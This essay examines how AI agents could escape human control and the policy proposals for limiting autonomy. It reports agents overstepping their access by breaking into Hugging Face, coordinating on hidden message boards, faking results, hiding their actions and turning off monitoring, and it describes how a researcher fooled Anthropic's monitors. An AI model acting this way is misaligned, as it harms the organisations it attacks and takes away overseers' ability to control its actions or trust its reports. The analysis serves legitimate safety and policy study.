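A system that stays on its developer's machines needs no money, but the developer can shut it down. If it copies itself elsewhere, the developer can no longer shut down the copy, but the copy has to rent or steal computers powerful enough to run it. The most capable models need many specialised chips, and most of those are in data centres whose owners monitor who uses them and expect payment. The difficulty of getting enough computing power is one of the better reasons to expect people to recover control.

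It is less reassuring when the agents are inside an AI company, where the chips are. In July OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research clusters. This attack bears more directly than any other episode on whether agents could keep hold of computing power, but outsiders know the least about it. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* explains that the outside investigators did not assess it because it happened after the period covered by the data OpenAI gave them.

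There is little evidence about whether an AI could get money for itself. Kahn reports that the research firm Transluce AI found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented, and even if the attempt was real, the agent may have had a goal other than getting money. An AI with money could buy computing power, and Bengio suggests that it could also pay people to act for it in the physical world, including criminals who would never learn that they were working for an AI.

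### Whether the agent would carry on

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how OpenAI would score their test, an aim that would end with the test. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, but that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

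However, some of the agents' actions went beyond their own tests. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes agents that were eager to make the group more capable even when this did nothing for their own task. Such a project can outlast any one agent, because new agents can read the messages and take over the work. It can also survive a partial clean-up. Closing one channel would not have been enough in this case. The investigators found four message boards on the same internal service, two of them set up within five hours of each other, and agents had also communicated in at least two places on the open internet.

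A system with no aim can also keep doing harm if it malfunctions. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. They argue that solving misalignment would not end this state, because nobody can guarantee that software will never malfunction. People would have to keep preventing disaster indefinitely by limiting what AI can affect, monitoring it constantly and having emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

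This is a good argument for emergency plans, but a malfunction is usually easier to stop than a system that resists being stopped. Knight Capital's router kept trading for 45 minutes because staff could not find the fault, but it did not hide the fault or switch itself back on. A malfunction is most likely to cause a lasting loss of control where the first few minutes do irreversible damage, or where people depend on the system too heavily to turn it off.

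### Defenders with AI of their own

If a system escaped human control, companies and governments would have their own AI systems to counter it, probably many more of them and with far more computing power. Bengio agrees that such systems could help, for example by detecting new pathogens, tracking fraud and strengthening computer security.

But Bengio would not rely on them alone. Defenders first need an AI they can trust, and a misaligned defender would add to the problem. Current computer security also mostly deals with attacks that people write carefully, one at a time, and might not cope with many different programs launched at once. Bengio worries most about a sudden jump in capability. If somebody found a better training method and applied it at full scale, the resulting AI could for a while be much more capable than any system available to stop it.

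The chance of stopping an escaped AI therefore depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI improves gradually, one that escapes will probably be no better than the systems others already run, and the defenders' greater numbers should give them a large advantage.

### METR's inspection of four companies

METR made the most thorough check so far of whether AI agents could stay out of control inside the companies that build them. It used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information on how the companies were using them. It examined the possibility of a "rogue deployment", which its *Progress Report* (2026) defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

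METR tested agents on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as they could easily check their progress. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent, all skills a hidden operation would need.

To judge what agents might attempt, METR collected incidents from public reports, private reports from the companies, and its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports a total of 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or hiding what they had done.

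METR also tested whether the companies would catch such behaviour. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and was able to disable or fool the monitoring with modest effort. However, the monitoring had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which METR says would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. Current models have to reason in writing to do anything difficult, and monitors can read that writing, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for these models to do what the researcher did.

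METR concluded overall that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. But it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

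These conclusions have limits. An active investigation begins only when somebody suspects a problem, so being good at investigating does little to protect a company that suspects nothing. METR's knowledge of incidents also depended partly on what the companies had noticed and chosen to share. According to METR's statement, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, the findings describe agents as of February and March 2026. At the rate METR's time horizons have been growing, they would have doubled more than twice between then and December.

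In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 AI agents ran a joint operation that nobody had approved or knew about, which is hard to call small. It was not strictly a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started every agent itself. Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, had expected a few separate breakouts. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is an expert's impression, since nobody has a way to measure that distance.

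METR's finding about shutdown has held up so far. OpenAI ended the July activity once it understood what was happening, and in September it stopped its best models altogether. METR's statement about long-term power also still fits the public evidence, because the agents' known aims concerned their tests. However, nobody outside OpenAI has published an assessment of the attack on OpenAI's own computers. METR predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and the scale of the July operation suggests that it was right.

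### Bengio's formula

Bengio offered a way to combine the steps of the whole route in 2023. The formula uses the probabilities of four statements, all of which assume that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way:

- P_A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms people at a vast array of tasks, at a price a midsize company can afford.
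- P_B is the probability, if A is true, that someone on Earth will intentionally tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- P_C is the probability, if A is true, that someone on Earth will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
- P_D is the probability, if A is true and either B or C happens, that existing defensive measures will prevent a catastrophe.

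The risk of a catastrophe is then

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The easiest way to calculate it is to subtract the chance that neither happens from 1.

Bengio left experts to supply the numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that P_A is 0.5, P_B is 0.1, P_C is 0.3 and P_D is 0.9. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the chance of at least one is 0.37. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.37 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.85%. Without P_C, the term for autonomy, it would be 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5%.

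With these values, autonomy accounts for nearly three quarters of the risk, but only because the example makes it three times as likely as malice. Changing one value at a time gives a better idea of which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 1.85% |
| No autonomy term (P_C = 0) | 0.5% |
| No malicious instruction (P_B = 0) | 1.5% |
| Superhuman AI is certain (P_A = 1) | 3.7% |
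| Defences work half the time (P_D = 0.5) | 9.25% |
| Defences work 99% of the time (P_D = 0.99) | 0.19% |

The overall probability depends most on how well the defences work. Someone who thinks they work 99% of the time will give an estimate 50 times lower than someone who thinks they work half the time, even if the two agree about everything else.

Bengio recommends averaging the result over a range of values for each term instead of entering a single best guess. This makes a difference when the terms vary together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is easy, P_C is 0.1 and P_D is 0.98, and if it is hard, P_C is 0.5 and P_D is 0.82. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.9, but the risk is about 0.2% in the easy case and 5% in the hard one, which averages 2.6%. Using only the best guesses gives 1.85%, because that calculation leaves out the possibility that several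 things go wrong for the same reason.

### Why "someone on Earth" matters

Statements B and C are about whether anyone at all does something, so they can be likely even if the behaviour is rare. If each of *n* builders independently has a probability *p* of producing a dangerous autonomous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 1,000 builders and a 0.1% probability for each, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

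In this example, 99.9% of builders are careful or lucky, but it is still more likely than not that somebody builds such a thing. This is the best answer to the view that hardly anyone would be foolish enough to do it. If all 1,000 builders became ten times safer, the chance that at least one of them does it would fall to about 10%. That is a big improvement, but it is still far above the 0.1% chance that each builder started with.

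Bengio says that cutting access to such AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. This is true in the first example, where having a thousandth as many builders lowers the chance of B or C from 37% to about 0.05%, and the total from 1.85% to about 0.002%. It would not be true if access were already very wide. With a million builders, each with a 0.1% chance of a failure, at least one failure is practically certain, and cutting their number to 1,000 still leaves a 63% chance. It also matters who loses access, because builders who obey a restriction may be the more careful ones.

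### Builders are not independent or equal

The 63% figure assumes that each builder fails independently, but real developers have a lot in common. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* traces two of the 2026 incidents to a training method behind much of AI's recent progress. A program checks a model's final answer, and if the answer is right, training reinforces everything the model did to reach it, including any cheating. If all developers use this method, they may well succeed or fail together.

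Shared methods make a failure less likely to happen but harder to deal with. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a method shared by 1,000 builders has a hidden flaw that gives each of them a 1% chance of disaster, and that there is no risk without the flaw. Each builder's risk is 0.1% on average, but the chance of at least one failure is about 10%, compared with 63% if the builders' risks were independent. When failures happen, though, about ten happen at once, and a defensive AI trained in the same way may have the flaw too.

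By contrast, the formula's assumption that B and C are independent of each other hardly affects the result. With the illustrative values, the chance that at least one happens is between 30% and 40% however they are related, so the total stays between 1.5% and 2%.

Builders also differ in how capable an AI they can build. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and if five builders each have a 0.1% chance of a failure, the chance of at least one is about 0.5%. The price in Statement A is low enough for a midsize company, which is why the number of builders becomes large. But by the time the thousandth builder can afford a superhuman AI, the leading companies will probably have a better one to stop it with. A failure at a leading company is therefore more worrying than one at a small firm, even though there are far more small firms.

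### How a rogue system would beat everyone else's AI

A common objection to Bengio's argument is that it skips the question of whether a rogue AI could be stopped. If superhuman AI becomes cheap, other people will also have it when someone releases a rogue system. The rogue system would have to defeat both those people and their AI systems.

The formula can account for future defences in P_D, but Bengio's definition mentions only existing ones. On a strict reading, an AI from 2033 would face only the defences of 2023, which would make P_D too low and the estimated risk too high. Anyone using the formula now should count the defences people are likely to have by then, which also requires forecasting how AI will develop.

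The objection is weaker if the defenders' AI is unavailable or inadequate. Alignment might be so difficult that nobody has a powerful system they can trust. Careful developers might hold back from building a powerful system while a careless group goes ahead. Causing a disaster might also take less capability than preventing one, which would give attackers a period in which nobody can stop them. Bengio's sudden jump would have the same effect. Each of these is plausible, but a critic can reasonably ask for an argument that at least one of them will happen, and the formula doesn't include one.

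The formula also leaves out how many times the defences have to work. If ten rogue systems appear separately and defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance that they stop all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Having many builders makes a failure more likely, and it can also make it more likely that at least one failure gets past a good defence. In practice, defenders would learn from each attempt, especially if the early ones were weak, so their chances might improve.

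### Estimates of the total

Christiano says that any estimate of the chance of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model of one or a set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency. His own estimate is about even odds if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He hopes the real chance is much lower because people will take more care, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

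Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Hindustan Times reports. Hubinger works on preventing such outcomes, and people who think the danger is small are less likely to choose that work. Yann LeCun, who knows the technology just as well, dismisses the idea of AI ruling humanity as science fiction.

Christiano also thinks superhuman AI could come much sooner than the ten years Bengio allows. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This estimate covers whether an AI would be able to do so, not whether it would try, and it doesn't require the AI to be cheap. Still, it suggests that 0.5 may be too low for P_A, though raising P_A to 1 would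 only double the result.

Something else must account for most of the gap between these estimates and 1.85%. In Bengio's formula, the total risk can never be higher than the chance that defences fail. Someone who thinks defences work 90% of the time cannot consistently put the risk above 10%, however reckless they expect builders to be. Someone who puts the risk at 50% must believe that defences fail at least half the time. The incidents of 2026 are little help in estimating how often defences would fail, because none of the agents involved was superhuman in Bengio's sense, and none is known to have resisted an attempt to shut it down.

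## Whether limits on autonomy can hold

If people can lose control of AI because somebody chose to give it more freedom, they could avoid this by not giving it that freedom. In Bengio's formula, that would lower P_C, the chance that somebody makes a superhuman AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned. But people would have to agree on what to forbid, and enough of them would have to comply.

### The case for stopping short

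Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people grow as they give up more control to an agent, and that nobody should take the last step. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The Knight Institute's scale goes by the user's role, but theirs goes by how much of a program's course the AI model decides:

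| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what details | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

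Language models sometimes state falsehoods convincingly, and this does more damage at each higher level of autonomy. A simple processor that does so misleads its reader, but a model that chooses tools may choose the wrong one, and a multi-step agent can base a whole job on the mistake. Mitchell and colleagues draw their line at the top level mainly because developers no longer control what code the agent can use there. At the first four levels, that control lets developers, for example, block the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code can get around such a block in a way the developers didn't anticipate.

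"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" accepts that more autonomous agents can also be more helpful, but finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. A bookkeeper who reads only an AI agent's own log can't make that kind of comparison.

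The analysis sorts claims from product descriptions, surveys and earlier research under 14 values, such as privacy and safety. It gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure the increase, so it can't show that the last step is much worse than the one before it.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion but define full autonomy differently. They call an AI fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and works without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against building one, ranging from existential threat to job losses, and reject the idea that a ban could be lifted once AI improves.

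Adewumi and colleagues also reply to six counterarguments. One is that people are a bottleneck and society would advance faster without them. Their answer is that people would be left with nothing meaningful to contribute. Another counterargument draws on Kant's view of autonomy as acting on moral principle, and holds that a truly autonomous AI would therefore be ethical. They respond that people are supposed to be autonomous too, and still wage wars. They welcome safety training, including a method reported to cut harmful outputs by 95%, but note that it does not guarantee safety.

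Some of their evidence is weak. They cite a rise in reported AI incidents from under 100 to over 600 after ChatGPT appeared, but many more people were using AI by then, and more journalists were writing about it. They also leave developers and other interested parties to work out what responsible oversight means in each case, even though developers would often profit from less oversight.

### Drawing a line through a matter of degree

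A law would need a more exact definition. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a 2026 bill that would limit what an AI system is capable of, regardless of how much autonomy it has. The bill's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill would also ban any AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

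These definitions cover quite different systems:

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Adewumi and colleagues | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accounts agent that pays 300 bills an hour with fixed tools and nobody checking | Not covered, because it writes no code | Not covered, because people set its goal | Not covered |
| A coding agent that asks before it runs each program it writes | Covered by their scale, but perhaps not by their fuller definition | Not covered | Covered only if it is near human level across many tasks |
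| A superhuman AI that only answers questions | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

It is unclear whether Mitchell and colleagues would forbid coding agents, because they define full autonomy in two ways. The wording of their scale would rule out these agents, which are among the most popular AI products. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent in a good sandbox would be acceptable under that definition.

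None of the three covers the accounts agent that nobody checks, although a company could lose control of its payments by using it. The definition Adewumi and colleagues use has a further problem, because developers may not know that a system can form its own objectives until it does. OpenAI, for example, did not give its agents the aim of collecting access for one another.

Critics of the bill make a similar complaint. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026) argues that no technical, scientific or legal definition can determine when a model has become superintelligent, and that such a broad ban would stop AI models from improving at all.

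Vagueness is a good objection to this wording but not to limits in general. Speed is also a matter of degree, but speed limits work because police can measure it. Regulators could limit how much money an agent may spend without a signature, or forbid it to change its own permissions. People would then design agents to get around the spending limit. An agent with a £500 ceiling could pay a £4,800 bill in ten instalments of £480, so the rule would also need a daily total. Rules like this can work for payments, where regulators know what to count, but regulators would have to write different rules for every kind of work.

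### Capable AI without goals

Bengio proposes building capable AI without goals. In 2025 he and others described a design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without acting in it. One component, a world model, would generate theories that could explain the data and estimate how likely each one is. A second would answer questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more likely theories. An AI with a goal may resist being switched off because it can't achieve the goal while off, and a system without goals would lack that reason.

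The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Suppose the accounts agent is about to use a stored password to pay a bill. The Scientist AI estimates a 70% chance that somebody left the password for the agent, in which case using it has a 1% chance of causing harm, and a 30% chance that the password belongs to the finance director, in which case the chance of harm is 90%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 28%. If the company blocks any action with a risk above 5%, the agent has to ask for permission. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would have put the risk at 1% and allowed the payment.

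The answer is only as good as the theories, and somebody still has to define harm, which is also the difficulty with LeCun's guardrails.

A more practical objection is that anyone with access to a goalless model can easily turn it into an agent. A programmer can ask the model which action is most likely to get a bill paid, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran the model in such a loop. Richards did not need to retrain the model. Auto-GPT often repeated steps without making progress, but today's agents use much the same loop with better models.

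Bengio's design therefore addresses the problem of AI having aims that nobody assigned, but not people's demand for agents. It would still be useful to defenders, who need an AI they can trust. It is less likely to replace agents in ordinary business, because companies want AI to carry out tasks such as paying bills, and the design only forecasts what would happen if someone did them.

### The cost of a person's attention

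Any rule that keeps people involved removes some of the autonomy customers are paying for. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) acknowledge in *Regulating AI Agents* that oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the main reason for using an agent.

In an experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better in the office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A person who approved every order could have prevented most of this, but that person would then have been more or less running the machine.

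Mitchell and colleagues can reply that they oppose only full autonomy, and that partly autonomous agents keep most of the benefits. This is plausible where software can enforce the limits, as Claude Code's auto mode does. It is less plausible where the limits depend on a person's attention, because customers are trying to save that attention.

The European Union has nevertheless made human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand and override them, and safely halt them with a stop button or something similar. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

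Gardhouse and colleagues found several reasons why Article 14 fits agents badly:

- It covers only high-risk systems, such as safety components of certain products and AI for listed uses like education and the courts. An agent that pays suppliers would probably fall outside it.
- Suppliers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the customer, but the Act does not clearly oblige the customer to put them into practice. Customers must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks appear.
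- An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has predicted what should trigger it, which is hard for an agent in unfamiliar situations.
- Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. Some actions have none.

Designers partly control the last of these. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, Railway extended its 48-hour undo period to programs. A payment system could similarly hold large transfers for a day. Article 14 might do more good by pushing companies to build in such delays than by having a person monitor a screen.

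People are unreliable even when they have time to act. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. The article also uses researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A badly designed duty of oversight could put many people in that position without making anyone safer.

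The EU has separate rules for the general-purpose models that most agents run on. Its code of practice lists loss of control as a systemic risk, but Gardhouse and colleagues found little in it about how to stop an agent. The code is also voluntary. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

### Slowing down together

A company that limits its AI's autonomy alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. In the race model, a rule requiring the same level of safety from every team wouldn't change their order, but a team that secretly ignored the rule could overtake others.

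People inside the companies say they feel this pressure. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The signers include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

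Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for mechanisms to use later, not for anyone to slow down yet. Their employers were broadly supportive. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Sam Altman suggested that companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The employees sacrificed little by signing, but their signatures make it harder for the companies to dismiss the danger as an outsider's fantasy.

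An agreement would also need a way to detect violations. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and estimate how much training a company is doing. They would find it much harder to tell how much freedom the company gives its agents, since a manager can change that in a settings menu. So governments could probably enforce a limit on the scale of training more easily than a limit on autonomy.

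AI companies have restricted themselves. OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests. These pauses took effect quickly and needed no new law, but each company decided when to resume. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that major AI companies have since signed a nonbinding White House agreement to develop AI responsibly.

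Internal limits also rely on controls that agents may be able to bypass. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Raus expects foreign rivals to ignore any American ban and the United States to be left without the improved models it needs for cyberdefence. Sanders and Casar want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. If those efforts failed, their bill would continue to bind American developers, so Raus's objection would still apply.

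### Making a developer answer for its choices

Raus would rather governments enforce existing laws against what AI systems do, such as hacking and fraud. California is attempting something similar. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws with no provisions on autonomous AI.

California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI competed unfairly by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. On public nuisance, it argues that unsafe testing endangers companies, public bodies and internet users, and that the testing's value to society is too small to justify the danger.

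According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court agrees, a developer could be liable for an attack it neither ordered nor wanted. This would give companies a reason to confine and monitor their models more carefully.

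The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and the figure means little unless we know what OpenAI counted as losing control. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has published its findings and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled yet.

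California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. At list prices, running the median OpenAI researcher's agents costs that much in under three months. The court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits could cost far more. The state is also asking for court orders that would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments, which would probably change OpenAI's behavior more than the fines would.

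### Burnham's call for a rule

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree on limits before AI can improve itself without human direction. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants countries to adopt: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and bad actors should not have access to AI.

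Britain will lead the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Burnham hopes the group will then agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, but has so far only called for one. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement could partly answer Raus's objection about foreign rivals.

His principle is broad enough to cover passive loss of control, which most of the other measures do not address. But "retain control" could require very little in practice. The Patriot crews kept a veto, and a minister who signed whatever an AI recommended would have one too. The agreement would have to require that people have enough time and information to use their veto, and the AI Security Institute could include this in the standards it is drafting.

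### A determined individual with an open model

Limits on autonomy are hardest to enforce against someone who wants to build a dangerous agent and has downloaded an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to run.

| Measure | Part of the route it addresses | Whom it binds | Would it reach this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duty of human oversight | How much freedom builders grant, and whether people can stop an accident | Suppliers of high-risk AI in the EU and, less strictly, their business customers, once the duties apply | No, if the use is private |
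| Employees' letter | Competition, and the time available to prepare defences | Nobody | No |
| Companies' own pauses and limits | Accidents in training and testing | The company that adopts them | No |
| California's lawsuit | Poor confinement and monitoring | OpenAI, if the state wins | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill | The decision to build very capable AI | Any person or company within reach of US law, if it passes | In principle |
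| Burnham's proposed rule | The decision to build, and oversight afterwards | Nobody yet | Only through the laws that countries then pass |

The Sanders-Casar bill would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison. That might deter a hobbyist or an ambitious startup founder, but not someone who wants to kill many people and does not expect to survive. The police would also have to find the person in time, and an agent running on rented computers may look like any other customer's program.

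The bill could do more by restricting those who publish models. It covers AI that somebody could easily modify to become superintelligent, so a company that released such a model would break the law even if the model had no goals or tools. This would also answer the Auto-GPT objection. Publishers are easier to watch than users because there are far fewer of them. However, a foreign publisher could ignore the law, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

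A company can worry about misuse without wanting to ban open models. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying it has never advocated a ban, although Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks. Amodei wants governments to crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A pause that bound only the leading companies could also help someone working from a downloaded open model. As long as open models are behind the best private ones, defenders have better AI than that person does. If open models were eight months behind and the leading companies paused for a year, open models could catch up four months before the pause ended. They might take longer if their developers depend on distilling the stronger models, which would have stopped improving.

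Defences are the only kind of measure that doesn't depend on the individual's cooperation. Burnham's government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill wouldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous agent, but it could make it harder for that agent to break into a hospital's computers.
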